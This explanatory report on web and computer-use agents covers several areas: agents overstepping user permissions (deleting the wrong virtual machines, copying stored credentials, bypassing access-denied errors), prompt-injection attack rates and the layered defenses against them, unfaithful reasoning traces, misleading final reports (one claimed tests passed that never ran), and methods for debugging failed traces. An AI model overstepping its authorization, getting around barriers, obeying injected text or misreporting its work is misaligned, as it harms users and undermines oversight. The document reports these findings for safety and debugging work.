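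OpenAI monitored its own staff's coding agents and found that some took actions users had not requested. In one case, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped their processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. In another case, a job could not read its files, and the agent searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. Outside the company, The Decoder reported a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6, running with full access and no sandbox, erased a user's home directory through a mistake with a temporary setting. These agents were all writing code, but a browser agent that can't find the order it was told to cancel could similarly cancel a different one.

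### What has changed in the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests closer to browser work. Agents carry out tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. The tasks involve ambiguous instructions, look-alike items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written set of rules for when the agent must pause for the user's approval.

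| Unwanted outcomes (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data disclosed without permission | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate, so each category presumably counts only the tasks that could produce that outcome. The written policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires during training. The policy did not reduce how often Astra disclosed data.

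Another test begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tasks are mostly low-stakes. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra's lower rate cannot come from training on the same test.

To estimate how often serious overreach occurs in real work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and had a monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. In one flagged run, the user wanted fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it wrote the accounts directly into the database. Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although most other categories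 of overreach were less frequent. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model raised this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

Stating a limit explicitly can greatly reduce unrequested actions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly.

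Limits are harder to follow when they change from one task to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, each with its own cloud browser. In one test, a dot completed a series of related tasks whose permissions often changed without an announcement, so it had to infer the new limits from records and context. It went beyond its task in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, for example by carrying information from one task into another. None of these violations was severe. In a separate test where someone explicitly changed a permission partway through a task, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases. Ending the session after each task would limit this carryover, but the agent would lose the memory that makes it convenient.

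### Why text on a page can redirect an agent

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's program looks up a customer in a database, it can send the name as a value that the database will never run as a command, whatever the customer has typed. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence and produces its next action from all of it. The harness can label each part, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight, but the labels are also text in the sequence, so they influence the model but don't guarantee that it will obey. SuperAlign, a security blog, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model for this reason.

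An agent needs many of the instructions it finds on websites, so telling it to ignore them all would not work. For example, a form may include an instruction to enter the order number without spaces. In the purchase-order task from OSWorld 2.0, a chat message changed the rules partway through, and the agent was supposed to follow it. The agent has to judge whether the person who wrote an instruction has authority over the task, which may not be clear from the text.

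Browsing exposes an agent to prompt injection more than most tasks do. Anthropic pointed out in November 2025 that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an injection, and that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms and download files, which gives an attacker many ways to use it. If a user asks for draft replies to some emails, a sentence in one of them could make the agent forward the others to a stranger.

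Agents can also follow improper instructions that seem to come from other agents. In one test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach a message board where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve access. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the improper instructions 52% of the time, the newer GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time, and Astra never did.

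### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its Chrome agent since the agent's pilot. In August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Later figures come from different tests.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, model alone (%) | With safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | Pilot version | 23.6 | 11.2 |
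| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| August 2026, new attacks by professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Same | Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.3 |

By general release, none of the attacks in the evaluation Anthropic first developed for the pilot worked against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without additional safeguards, so Anthropic retired the evaluation and collected stronger attacks. Anthropic had also replaced the model that graded the evaluation and added manual review, which removed some false alarms. Part of the decline in successful attacks over time may therefore come from better grading.

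The two rows for Opus 4.5 cover the same model but different attacks. In November 2025, new safeguards cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths. The strongest safeguards from that month cut successes among the newer attacks by only about one-twentieth, so most of the protection did not carry over.

The system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, lists no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. By the rule of three used earlier, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming future attacks resemble those in the test.

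### Why the rates are not comparable

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. It is good for checking that a new model has not become worse, but the attack success rate drifts toward zero as developers train against similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the agent's responses, so the result depends on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts allowed.

Published attack success rates are also calculated in different ways. Anthropic's November 2025 attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the reported figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. Other tests report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is the attacker's version of pass@k. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and the attacker had 100 attempts per scenario, the same agent's reported rate would be about 1% by the first method and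 63% by the second.

Real attack attempts are not independent. According to figures VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some scenarios must have withstood repeated attacks. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, so the success rate for one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate for another.

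In OpenAI's figures, the gap between two models depends heavily on the test. On its internal test, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, with 15 attempts per scenario, the rates were 27.0% and 8.5%, a threefold improvement. Astra may do so well on the internal test because it uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. The Decoder reports rates of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts. The attacks may differ from those in OpenAI's test, so these numbers alone are not enough to rank the two companies' models.

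### The defenses

Developers first train the model to recognize attacks. During training, Anthropic shows Claude prompt injections inside simulated web pages and rewards it for refusing to follow them. When a new attack works, the company adds it to a library for training later models. This training makes the model more resistant on any website, but this depends on it having seen similar attacks.

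A content classifier screens what the agent reads. In Claude in Chrome, small detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan each page the agent reads and each email it opens. If a probe detects a likely attack, the harness warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The agent can usually continue with its task, so a false alarm does little harm. If the probes miss an attack, it reaches the model with no warning.

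The third defense is the classifier that compares each action with the user's request before it runs. If the user asked for draft replies, the classifier can block an attempt to forward the inbox to a new address, whether an attack caused it or the agent overreached by itself. It can miss a harmful action that fits the request, such as booking a worse hotel because a page persuaded the agent to. OpenAI found that its action reviewer for dots performed somewhat less well when it was unclear what the user had authorized.

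These layers are not fully independent either. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the action check has access to the latest screenshot, so it may be exposed to the same hostile text as the agent. For its newest test, Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the probes and the action check, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

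One argument that current injection success rates are low enough is that agents rarely encounter attacks. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection and 0.3% of injections succeed. The agent would then obey an injection on about one page in 3.3 million. Anthropic also found that all the attacks that worked against Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. OpenAI sent Dots 16,600 attack emails among ordinary ones, over 100 runs, and none succeeded. An automated attacker that revised its email after each failure also failed in all 2,638 attempts.

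An attacker with an account can privately try many attacks against the same product and publish only one that works. That attack's success rate against other users could be far above the average in a test. Since millions of people use the same few models, an attack that works once can also be repeated widely. Anthropic reports a success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on its internal test, but at that rate a million encounters could still produce up to 800 successes.

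Human testers also find weaknesses that automated ones miss. Testers who attacked dots by posing as colleagues and online services exposed weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested. It judged the remaining attacks hard to set up and often hard to reproduce.

Low rates of successful attacks make it reasonable to let an agent read pages and fill in forms on familiar sites, but not to leave it alone with a bank account, where a single successful attack could do serious harm. Anthropic tells users that "The risk is not zero" and strongly advises against using its Chrome agent to manage financial accounts or medical information. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Limiting the sites an agent can open and the actions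 it can take protects the user even when an attack gets past the model.

### Pages designed to mislead people

Some pages mislead an agent without giving it instructions. They use what designers call dark patterns, which also work on people. For example, a shop may add insurance to the cart in advance, preselect a subscription, or make "Accept all" much easier to find than the button that refuses tracking.

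In *DECEPTICON* (2025), a benchmark of 700 web tasks containing such designs, the designs steered agents to the unwanted result in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. BLIND-ACT also reported that agents overlooked preset subscriptions and permission levels.

Defenses against prompt injection do not work well here because a preselected subscription contains no hostile instruction for a classifier to find, and pressing "Continue" looks like a normal step in the purchase the user requested. Before paying, the agent needs to compare every item and recurring charge in the order with the user's instruction. Checking for a criterion such as "the order contains one jacket and no subscription" would catch the extra charge while the agent can still remove it.

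## What reasoning traces show and what they leave out

A list of clicks can show that an agent submitted the jacket return with the refund set to store credit, but not why. Suppose two runs end this way after the same clicks: "Return item", "other" as the reason, and "Submit return". In the first run the model wrote, "The refund is already set to the original card, so I can submit." In the second it wrote, "'My card' probably means the shop's gift card, so store credit is right." The first agent misread the form, and the second misunderstood the user. A clearer instruction, such as "refund the Visa card I paid with", would help the second agent but probably not the first.

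Stated reasoning can also record the options an agent rejected, such as the week-by-week calendar view in the Doodle task, and explain why a run ended. When an agent stops without submitting a form, its reasoning may show that it judged the task finished, judged it impossible, or left a decision to the user. The list of clicks may look the same in all three cases. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trace. In their example, an agent misinterprets the instruction at its first step, and nobody notices until it gets stuck in an endless loop.

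### Beliefs that are false

A reasoning trace records how the model interpreted a page, and that interpretation may be wrong. *HalluClear* (2026), which classifies such errors, distinguishes misreading one element from misunderstanding the state of the whole screen. In one of its cases, an agent decided it had to enter the third digit of a number, although it had not yet activated the input field.

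Some false beliefs come from the model's plan. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a list of the actions available on each live web page and asked it to choose one. Of its 2,071 choices, 32.6% were not on the list. These were most often "Search", "Explore" or "Find" controls that suited the model's plan but did not exist on the page.

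A model may also read a screenshot correctly and still state something else. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* tested this by altering one value in the page text and leaving the screenshot unchanged. Given only the screenshot, GPT-5.4 read 93% of 120 items correctly. When also given the altered text, it reported the altered value for 51% of the items it had read correctly. On unaltered live pages whose saved text was out of date, four open models reported the old value in 38% to 88% of 42 cases.

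A false belief is still useful to a developer because it often explains the click. Across 120 of these conflicts, GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when its stated belief matched the altered text, and 26% when it matched the screenshot. The error can also explain much of what the agent does next. In short browser tasks that needed at least two clicks, when three open models followed altered text at the first step, they recovered at most 3% of the time, even though every later page was accurate.

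### Influences that go unmentioned

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the written steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it. Researchers cannot easily observe that process, so they usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

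faithfulness = (answers changed by a hint that the reasoning acknowledges) / (all answers changed by a hint)

The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an influential hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

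Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for every model. The rates also depend on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgment, and three methods of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

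Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from web browsing, but models also leave influences out of their reasoning when no hints are planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of ordinary prompts to find what causes a model's behavior. It found that the reasoning sometimes omitted important parts of a decision, and that a reader sometimes could not have predicted the model's action from it. On a shopping site, a product's position at the top of the page could plausibly influence an agent whose reasoning mentions only the price.

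### Summaries in place of the original reasoning

Developers often cannot read a model's original reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI's API did not return its models' reasoning but could return a summary on request. Anthropic's API returned a summary for the Claude 4 models, although it had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, and Google's offered "thought summaries" for Gemini. Providers can change this with each model, so developers should check the current documentation for the model they use and note in each trace whether the reasoning is original or summarized. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can save the original reasoning.

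A provider's summary of a model's reasoning may omit the sentence that explains a failure. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Neither figure applies directly to provider summaries, which differ from final answers.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained separate reasoning entries, and the median entry was 40 characters long, about the length of "Checking the refund options on the form." The researchers take this as a sign that the logs held summaries of the agents' reasoning.

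The agents' closing reports also left out most of their actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any readable report has to omit most actions, but these reports were also skewed. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and had never run them. These were coding agents, and nobody has yet made the same comparison for browser agents on this scale.

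### Actions that contradict the reasoning

In a hotel-booking task in *Gaming the Judge* (2026), the agent wrote that it needed to select March 30 as the check-in date, then clicked March 31. Measured rates of such mismatches between reasoning and action range from about 1% to 25%, depending on the task, the model and the method.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em and state each decision on a labeled line before acting. The action differed from the stated decision 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked up options that the model had mentioned but rejected.

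The larger problem in Wang's experiment came one step earlier, when Haiku's decisions did not follow from its reasoning. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It restated the rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but then decided to call because the hand seemed "marginal". Haiku made 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions, and 99.5% of the errors were too cautious. In a second experiment, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

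Unlike a poker player, who only has to name a move, an agent on a touchscreen also has to carry out its decision by tapping in the right place. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of a phone agent, GUI-Owl-7B, with its actions over 10,000 steps. A panel of three models inferred which action the reasoning called for.

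| | Steps | Correct actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and action agreed | 7,507 | 73.7 |
| Reasoning and action disagreed | 2,493 | 18.3 |

The panel was right on about 90% of 648 hand-picked steps, so some of the 2,493 disagreements may be false alarms. But the gap in accuracy is large enough that a disagreement is a good reason to inspect a step. In a sample of 108 disagreements, 61% involved the wrong type of action, such as a scroll instead of a tap, and 37% involved the wrong target.

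An agent's reasoning and action can agree and both be wrong. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each with the correct action. In 14 of 18 combinations of phone agent and dataset, correct reasoning with a wrong action was more common than wrong reasoning with a correct action. Even the largest models, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned correctly but acted wrongly in more than 10% of steps. A correct action after wrong reasoning is easy to miss because the step succeeds, but an agent that picked the right button for the wrong reason may fail when the page changes.

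Simple rules can find some contradictions automatically. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) penalizes an agent during training if, for example, it writes that it will type and then clicks. A developer could run similar rules over saved traces, but a rule that compares only types of action would miss the contradiction in the hotel booking, where the agent planned a click and made one. Wang's results suggest a better check, in which the agent writes its decision in a fixed form, such as "select March 30", and the harness compares this with the label of the control the agent is about to click. These checks would not help when an agent recognizes a problem and goes ahead anyway, as some did in BLIND-ACT.

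### When reasoning is more informative

The hint experiments may understate how much a developer can learn from reasoning, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out. A model that needs the written steps to reach a decision can leave less out of them.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that moves files but must not move or delete locked ones. Occasional notices state that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent must work that out from the history. For example, a file that began unlocked is locked after three changes. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts. With reasoning, it did so in 1.4% to 2.3%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

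The researchers then replaced the reasoning to see whether its content mattered. Filler text of the same length did not produce the benefit. When they inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, the agent acted on the inserted text, even though its own history contradicted it. The written reasoning was therefore a cause of the action, at least in this task. Qu and colleagues found something similar in phone agents. When they held the reasoning constant and sampled the action repeatedly, the agent made nearly the same decision each time on most steps.

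These results apply to reasoning written at the moment of the action. Older notes can mislead both the agent and a developer. In one test, Qwen3-8B had a note that a file was unlocked, but a later notice meant that it was now locked. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with the old notes and in 10 without them. With both the old notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases.

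The evidence for this side comes from small open models, and the file task has only a handful of commands. A browser agent does some similar work, such as deciding which of several orders is the latest, but many of its steps are routine clicks that require little thought. Relying on reasoning is also risky in practice, because a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not it is true. *Gaming the Judge* found that AI models grading a run often give more weight to the agent's reasoning than to the screenshots and actions. Dong, Zhou and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning could likewise lead users to approve harmful actions.

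A developer should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it lacks. If the model wrote that the refund was set to the card, that is good evidence that it misread the page, and the developer can check the screenshot to confirm this. But an advertisement on the page may have influenced the choice even if the reasoning never mentions it.

### Which record answers which question

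A developer can compare the agent's stated reasoning with records of the observation (usually a screenshot), the action sent to the browser, and the site state.

| Question | Best record | Why another record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model understand the instruction? | Stated reasoning | The same clicks can fit several readings |
| What was on the page? | Screenshot, and any page text the model received | The reasoning may describe the page wrongly |
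| What did the agent do? | Action sent, with the position the harness clicked | The reasoning may name a different control |
| Did the change take effect? | Site state | The page can display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing |
| What caused the choice? | None alone | The reasoning may omit the cause |

For the last question, the reasoning gives the developer a hypothesis. The developer can test it by changing the suspected cause, running the task several times and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

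*Tactile* (2026) points out that a screenshot usually does not show whether a control is enabled or has keyboard focus, so a developer may need the accessibility tree to see why typing had no effect. A page can also change while the model is reasoning. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes that an action can be correct for the screen the agent saw but outdated by the time the harness carries it out. A trace that records the time of each screenshot and click makes this delay visible.

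*StateAct* (2026) notes that a screenshot also cannot show the formula behind a spreadsheet total, but is the better record when the result is visual, such as a chart's layout.

In the two jacket runs, the action log shows that neither agent touched the refund setting, and the shop's record confirms a refund to store credit. The screenshot shows "store credit" selected on the form, which contradicts the first agent's reasoning but matches the second's. Only the user can say which card they meant by "my card".

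## Finding the cause of a failure in a trace

Huo and colleagues point out that an agent's mistake may become visible only dozens of steps later. A developer therefore has to work back through the trace to find the step that likely caused the failure, and then test whether it did.

### The procedure

Take the jacket return in which the refund went to store credit instead of the customer's card.

1. Confirm from the site state that the run failed. The developer opens the order and checks where the shop sent the refund, since a checker may have rejected correct work. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a program first checks the final state to decide which runs failed, and only then does a model look for causes. The developer should also note whether the task was ever complete. Reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) record this for every failed run, which separates agents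 that never did the work from agents that did it and failed to stop.

2. Align the observations, reasoning, actions and changes to the site state by time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, had people examine 204 failed desktop runs using screenshots from just before and just after each action.

3. Find the first step where the agent's belief differs from the facts. The annotators for *CUADebug* started at the final failure and worked back to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only inherited one. In the jacket run, the refund went wrong at submission, but the error began when the form opened and the model wrote that the card was already selected. If the agent got stuck in a loop, the developer should mark the step where it entered the loop, as *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) does. That paper's analyzer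 also compares the failed trace with successful ones, which can reveal a wrong turn that the agent's reasoning never mentions.

4. Decide whether the agent could have recovered later. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. Leaving out the critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 62% of the errors, another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% went unrepaired but had no effect. If the agent had corrected the refund setting before submitting the form, its misreading would not have mattered.

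5. Name the responsible part. The table below shows how the same wrong refund could come from any of five parts.

6. Test the diagnosis by replaying the run from that step with one thing changed.

| Responsible part | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The user wrote "my card" but has both a Visa card and a gift card at the shop |
| Observation | The screenshot cut off the refund setting |
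| Model | The screenshot showed "store credit", but the model wrote "original card" |
| Harness | The model requested a click on "original card", but the harness clicked elsewhere |
| Website | The page showed the card as selected, but the server stored "store credit" |

The evidence in a trace is not always enough to identify the cause of a failure. *EgoUseBench* allows its judge to leave a cause unassigned, and 242 of its 1,505 failures still had no label after human review. People also disagree about which step was faulty. Two annotators working separately on the *CUADebug* runs chose the same step 85.8% of the time.

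### Replaying a run with one change

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt by chance, so a successful rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test with a control. The software restores the run to the point just before the suspected step by repeating the recorded actions, and it checks that every observation matches the original exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. For the control, it restores the same point, repeats the agent's original action and again lets the agent continue. The effect of the change is

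effect = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

Suppose the developer runs 20 continuations of each kind for the jacket. With the refund set to the card, 16 succeed, while six still succeed with the original mistake because the agent sometimes notices the wrong setting before it submits the form. The effect is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points, which supports the diagnosis. If 16 had succeeded in each condition, the developer would have to look for another cause.

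This method needs software that a developer can reset, because repeating the recorded actions on a live shop could submit a second return. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which deals with systems of several agents, supplies the saved results of the earlier steps instead of repeating them. The system runs live only from the changed step, and everything after that may differ from the original run. On a website, saved results would restore what the agent had seen but not what the site had stored, so the agent might act as if a half-completed return form were open when the shop had no such form.

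A developer without a resettable copy of the site can still test the suspected step on its own. They sample the model's next action many times from the input saved at that step, then do the same with one thing changed, such as the wording of the instruction. Comparing the two sets of actions shows whether the change affects the model's decision at that step, but not whether the agent would then complete the task.

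### One deadline for eight tracks

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes a run in which the final answer alone would suggest the wrong cause. The agent had to list the submission deadline for every track of ICSE 2002, a software engineering conference. It used a small, 8-billion-parameter model and could search the web and read pages. It did not fill in forms or change records, so the first step of the procedure uses a verified answer instead of the site state.

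| Track | Deadline the agent found | Deadline in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | September 25, 2001 | October 21, 2001 |
| Doctoral symposium | January 6, 2002 | October 21, 2001 |
| Panels | September 18, 2001 | October 21, 2001 |
| Workshops, tutorials and one other track | October 21, 2001 | October 21, 2001 |

The agent gave October 21 for all eight tracks, which was right for only three. The trace shows that it had collected the different dates during its first nine rounds of searching and reading. It went wrong when it wrote the answer, which ended the run and left it no chance to recover. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the agent had stopped looking after finding one date, and would tell it to search more thoroughly.

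The question was clear, the website had the dates, and the agent had received them, so the fault lies in either the model or the harness. The paper attributes the failure to how the model composed its answer, but the same failure could occur if the harness had dropped the earlier pages from the model's context. A developer would inspect the exact input to the final model call; if it contains all the dates, the model is at fault.

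This replay is easy because it needs no website. The developer gives the model the same input several times, with and without a new requirement to quote the source of each date. If the different deadlines appear only when the model has to quote its sources, the diagnosis is probably right.

### Three ways to finish with a wrong answer

The paper calls this failure "synthesis collapse", one of three patterns it identifies. It tends to occur when the answer has many rows and a repeated value or "not found" would look valid.

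In a search loop, the agent makes at least five similar searches in a row and learns nothing new. This happens when a page describes a fact in different words from the question. In one run on a question about two researchers' editorial roles at a database journal, the agent kept searching for the journal's "editorial board" in rounds 7 to 12 and got back a page it had already read in round 3. In another run, it reported that it had found nothing for any of the six years, although it had retrieved relevant roles several times.

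Premature termination means that the agent answers before using half of its allowed rounds and misses more than 40% of the required items. Questions that ask for a complete list tend to trigger it. One agent, asked for every Angry Birds animated series released over three years, stopped after five rounds with two of the seven items.

The researchers trained three versions of the model on different mixtures of human-checked and synthetic tasks and tested them on 150 questions. A run can show more than one pattern.

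| Model | Wrong answers or no answer | Search loop (%) | Early stop (%) | Synthesis collapse (%) | At least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 117 | 31 | 14 | 7 | 46 |
| Human-checked tasks only | 103 | 41 | 33 | 19 | 75 |
| Half synthetic | 104 | 41 | 28 | 22 | 79 |
| Two-thirds synthetic | 100 | 25 | 39 | 18 | 71 |

Training mostly taught the model to finish. The version with the most synthetic tasks gave an answer to 96.0% of the questions, compared with 50.7% before training, but its share of fully correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. The training reward helps explain why:

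reward = correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.5 × tool use

An agent that stopped after six rounds with a completely wrong answer still scored 0.8, because its answer was well formed and it had used its tools properly.

The paper proposes a different repair for each pattern but gives no test results for them. For search loops, the harness should keep the evidence already found and check that new searches differ from old ones. For early stops, a completion gate should check that the answer covers every requested item, and training should reward tool use only when the answer is at least partly right. For synthesis collapse, the agent should link every value in the answer to a retrieved passage.

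The researchers tested larger limits. Quadrupling the context raised one agent's score on the journal question from 0.33 to 0.67 but did not stop the loop, and it slightly lowered the trained models' average scores across all the questions. When the researchers doubled the allowed rounds from 8 to 16, the share of failures counted as early stops rose from 8% to 33% for the model trained on human-checked tasks. Part of that increase comes from the definition, since an incomplete answer after seven rounds counts as an early stop only under the higher limit.

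### How well models find the critical step

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent 62.5 hours annotating 170 failed runs for *AgentRx*, or about 22 minutes per run. Because reading traces takes so long, several research groups have tried using models to find the critical step, meaning the earliest error from which the run did not recover.

AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, turns the agent's rules and tool descriptions into checks and adds more based on what happens during the run. For example, if the agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 available T-shirt options, a check recounts the options in the shop's data. The system logs each violation with its evidence, and a model uses the log to identify the critical step and assign the failure one of nine causes. In the researchers' own tests, AgentRx improved accuracy in locating the critical step by an average of 75% over earlier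 methods.

TrajDebug, built by Qi and colleagues, tracks what happens to each error after it occurs. It first summarizes distant steps and keeps nearby ones in detail, so that a long trace fits in the model's context. For each step, a model looks for a mistaken statement, and the system discards the suspected error unless the model can quote both the statement and the text that contradicts it. The system then groups repeated signs of the same error and checks whether the agent fixed it and whether it had a lasting effect, such as a wrong order or a broken requirement. An error that the agent fixed only after using up more than half of the run also counts as having a lasting effect. A model then chooses the critical step from the remaining errors.

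Qi and colleagues tested the system on 869 failed runs from seven data sets and compared it with seven models that received only the trace and a request to find the critical step. An answer counted only if it matched the annotated step exactly. The table shows results for four of the data sets and the average over all seven. WebShop is a simulated online shop, Who&When contains research tasks done by teams of agents, τ²-Bench covers customer service, and SWE-Bench Pro covers programming.

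| Critical step found (%) | WebShop | Who&When, hand-built teams | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 41.5 | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 42.8 | 15.1 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 17.2 | 42.8 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.3 | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.4 | 29.4 |
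| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0 | 20.7 | 52.5 | 17.4 | 31.3 |
| AgentRx | 18.0 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 5.8 | 23.1 |
| TrajDebug | 26.0 | 22.4 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 34.1 |

TrajDebug had the best average accuracy but still missed the critical step in about two-thirds of cases. It ran on Qwen3-235B, which averaged 25.7% on its own, so the method added about eight percentage points. Its advantage was clearest on long traces. On the longest, its accuracy stayed above 20%, while the best alternative fell to about 14%.

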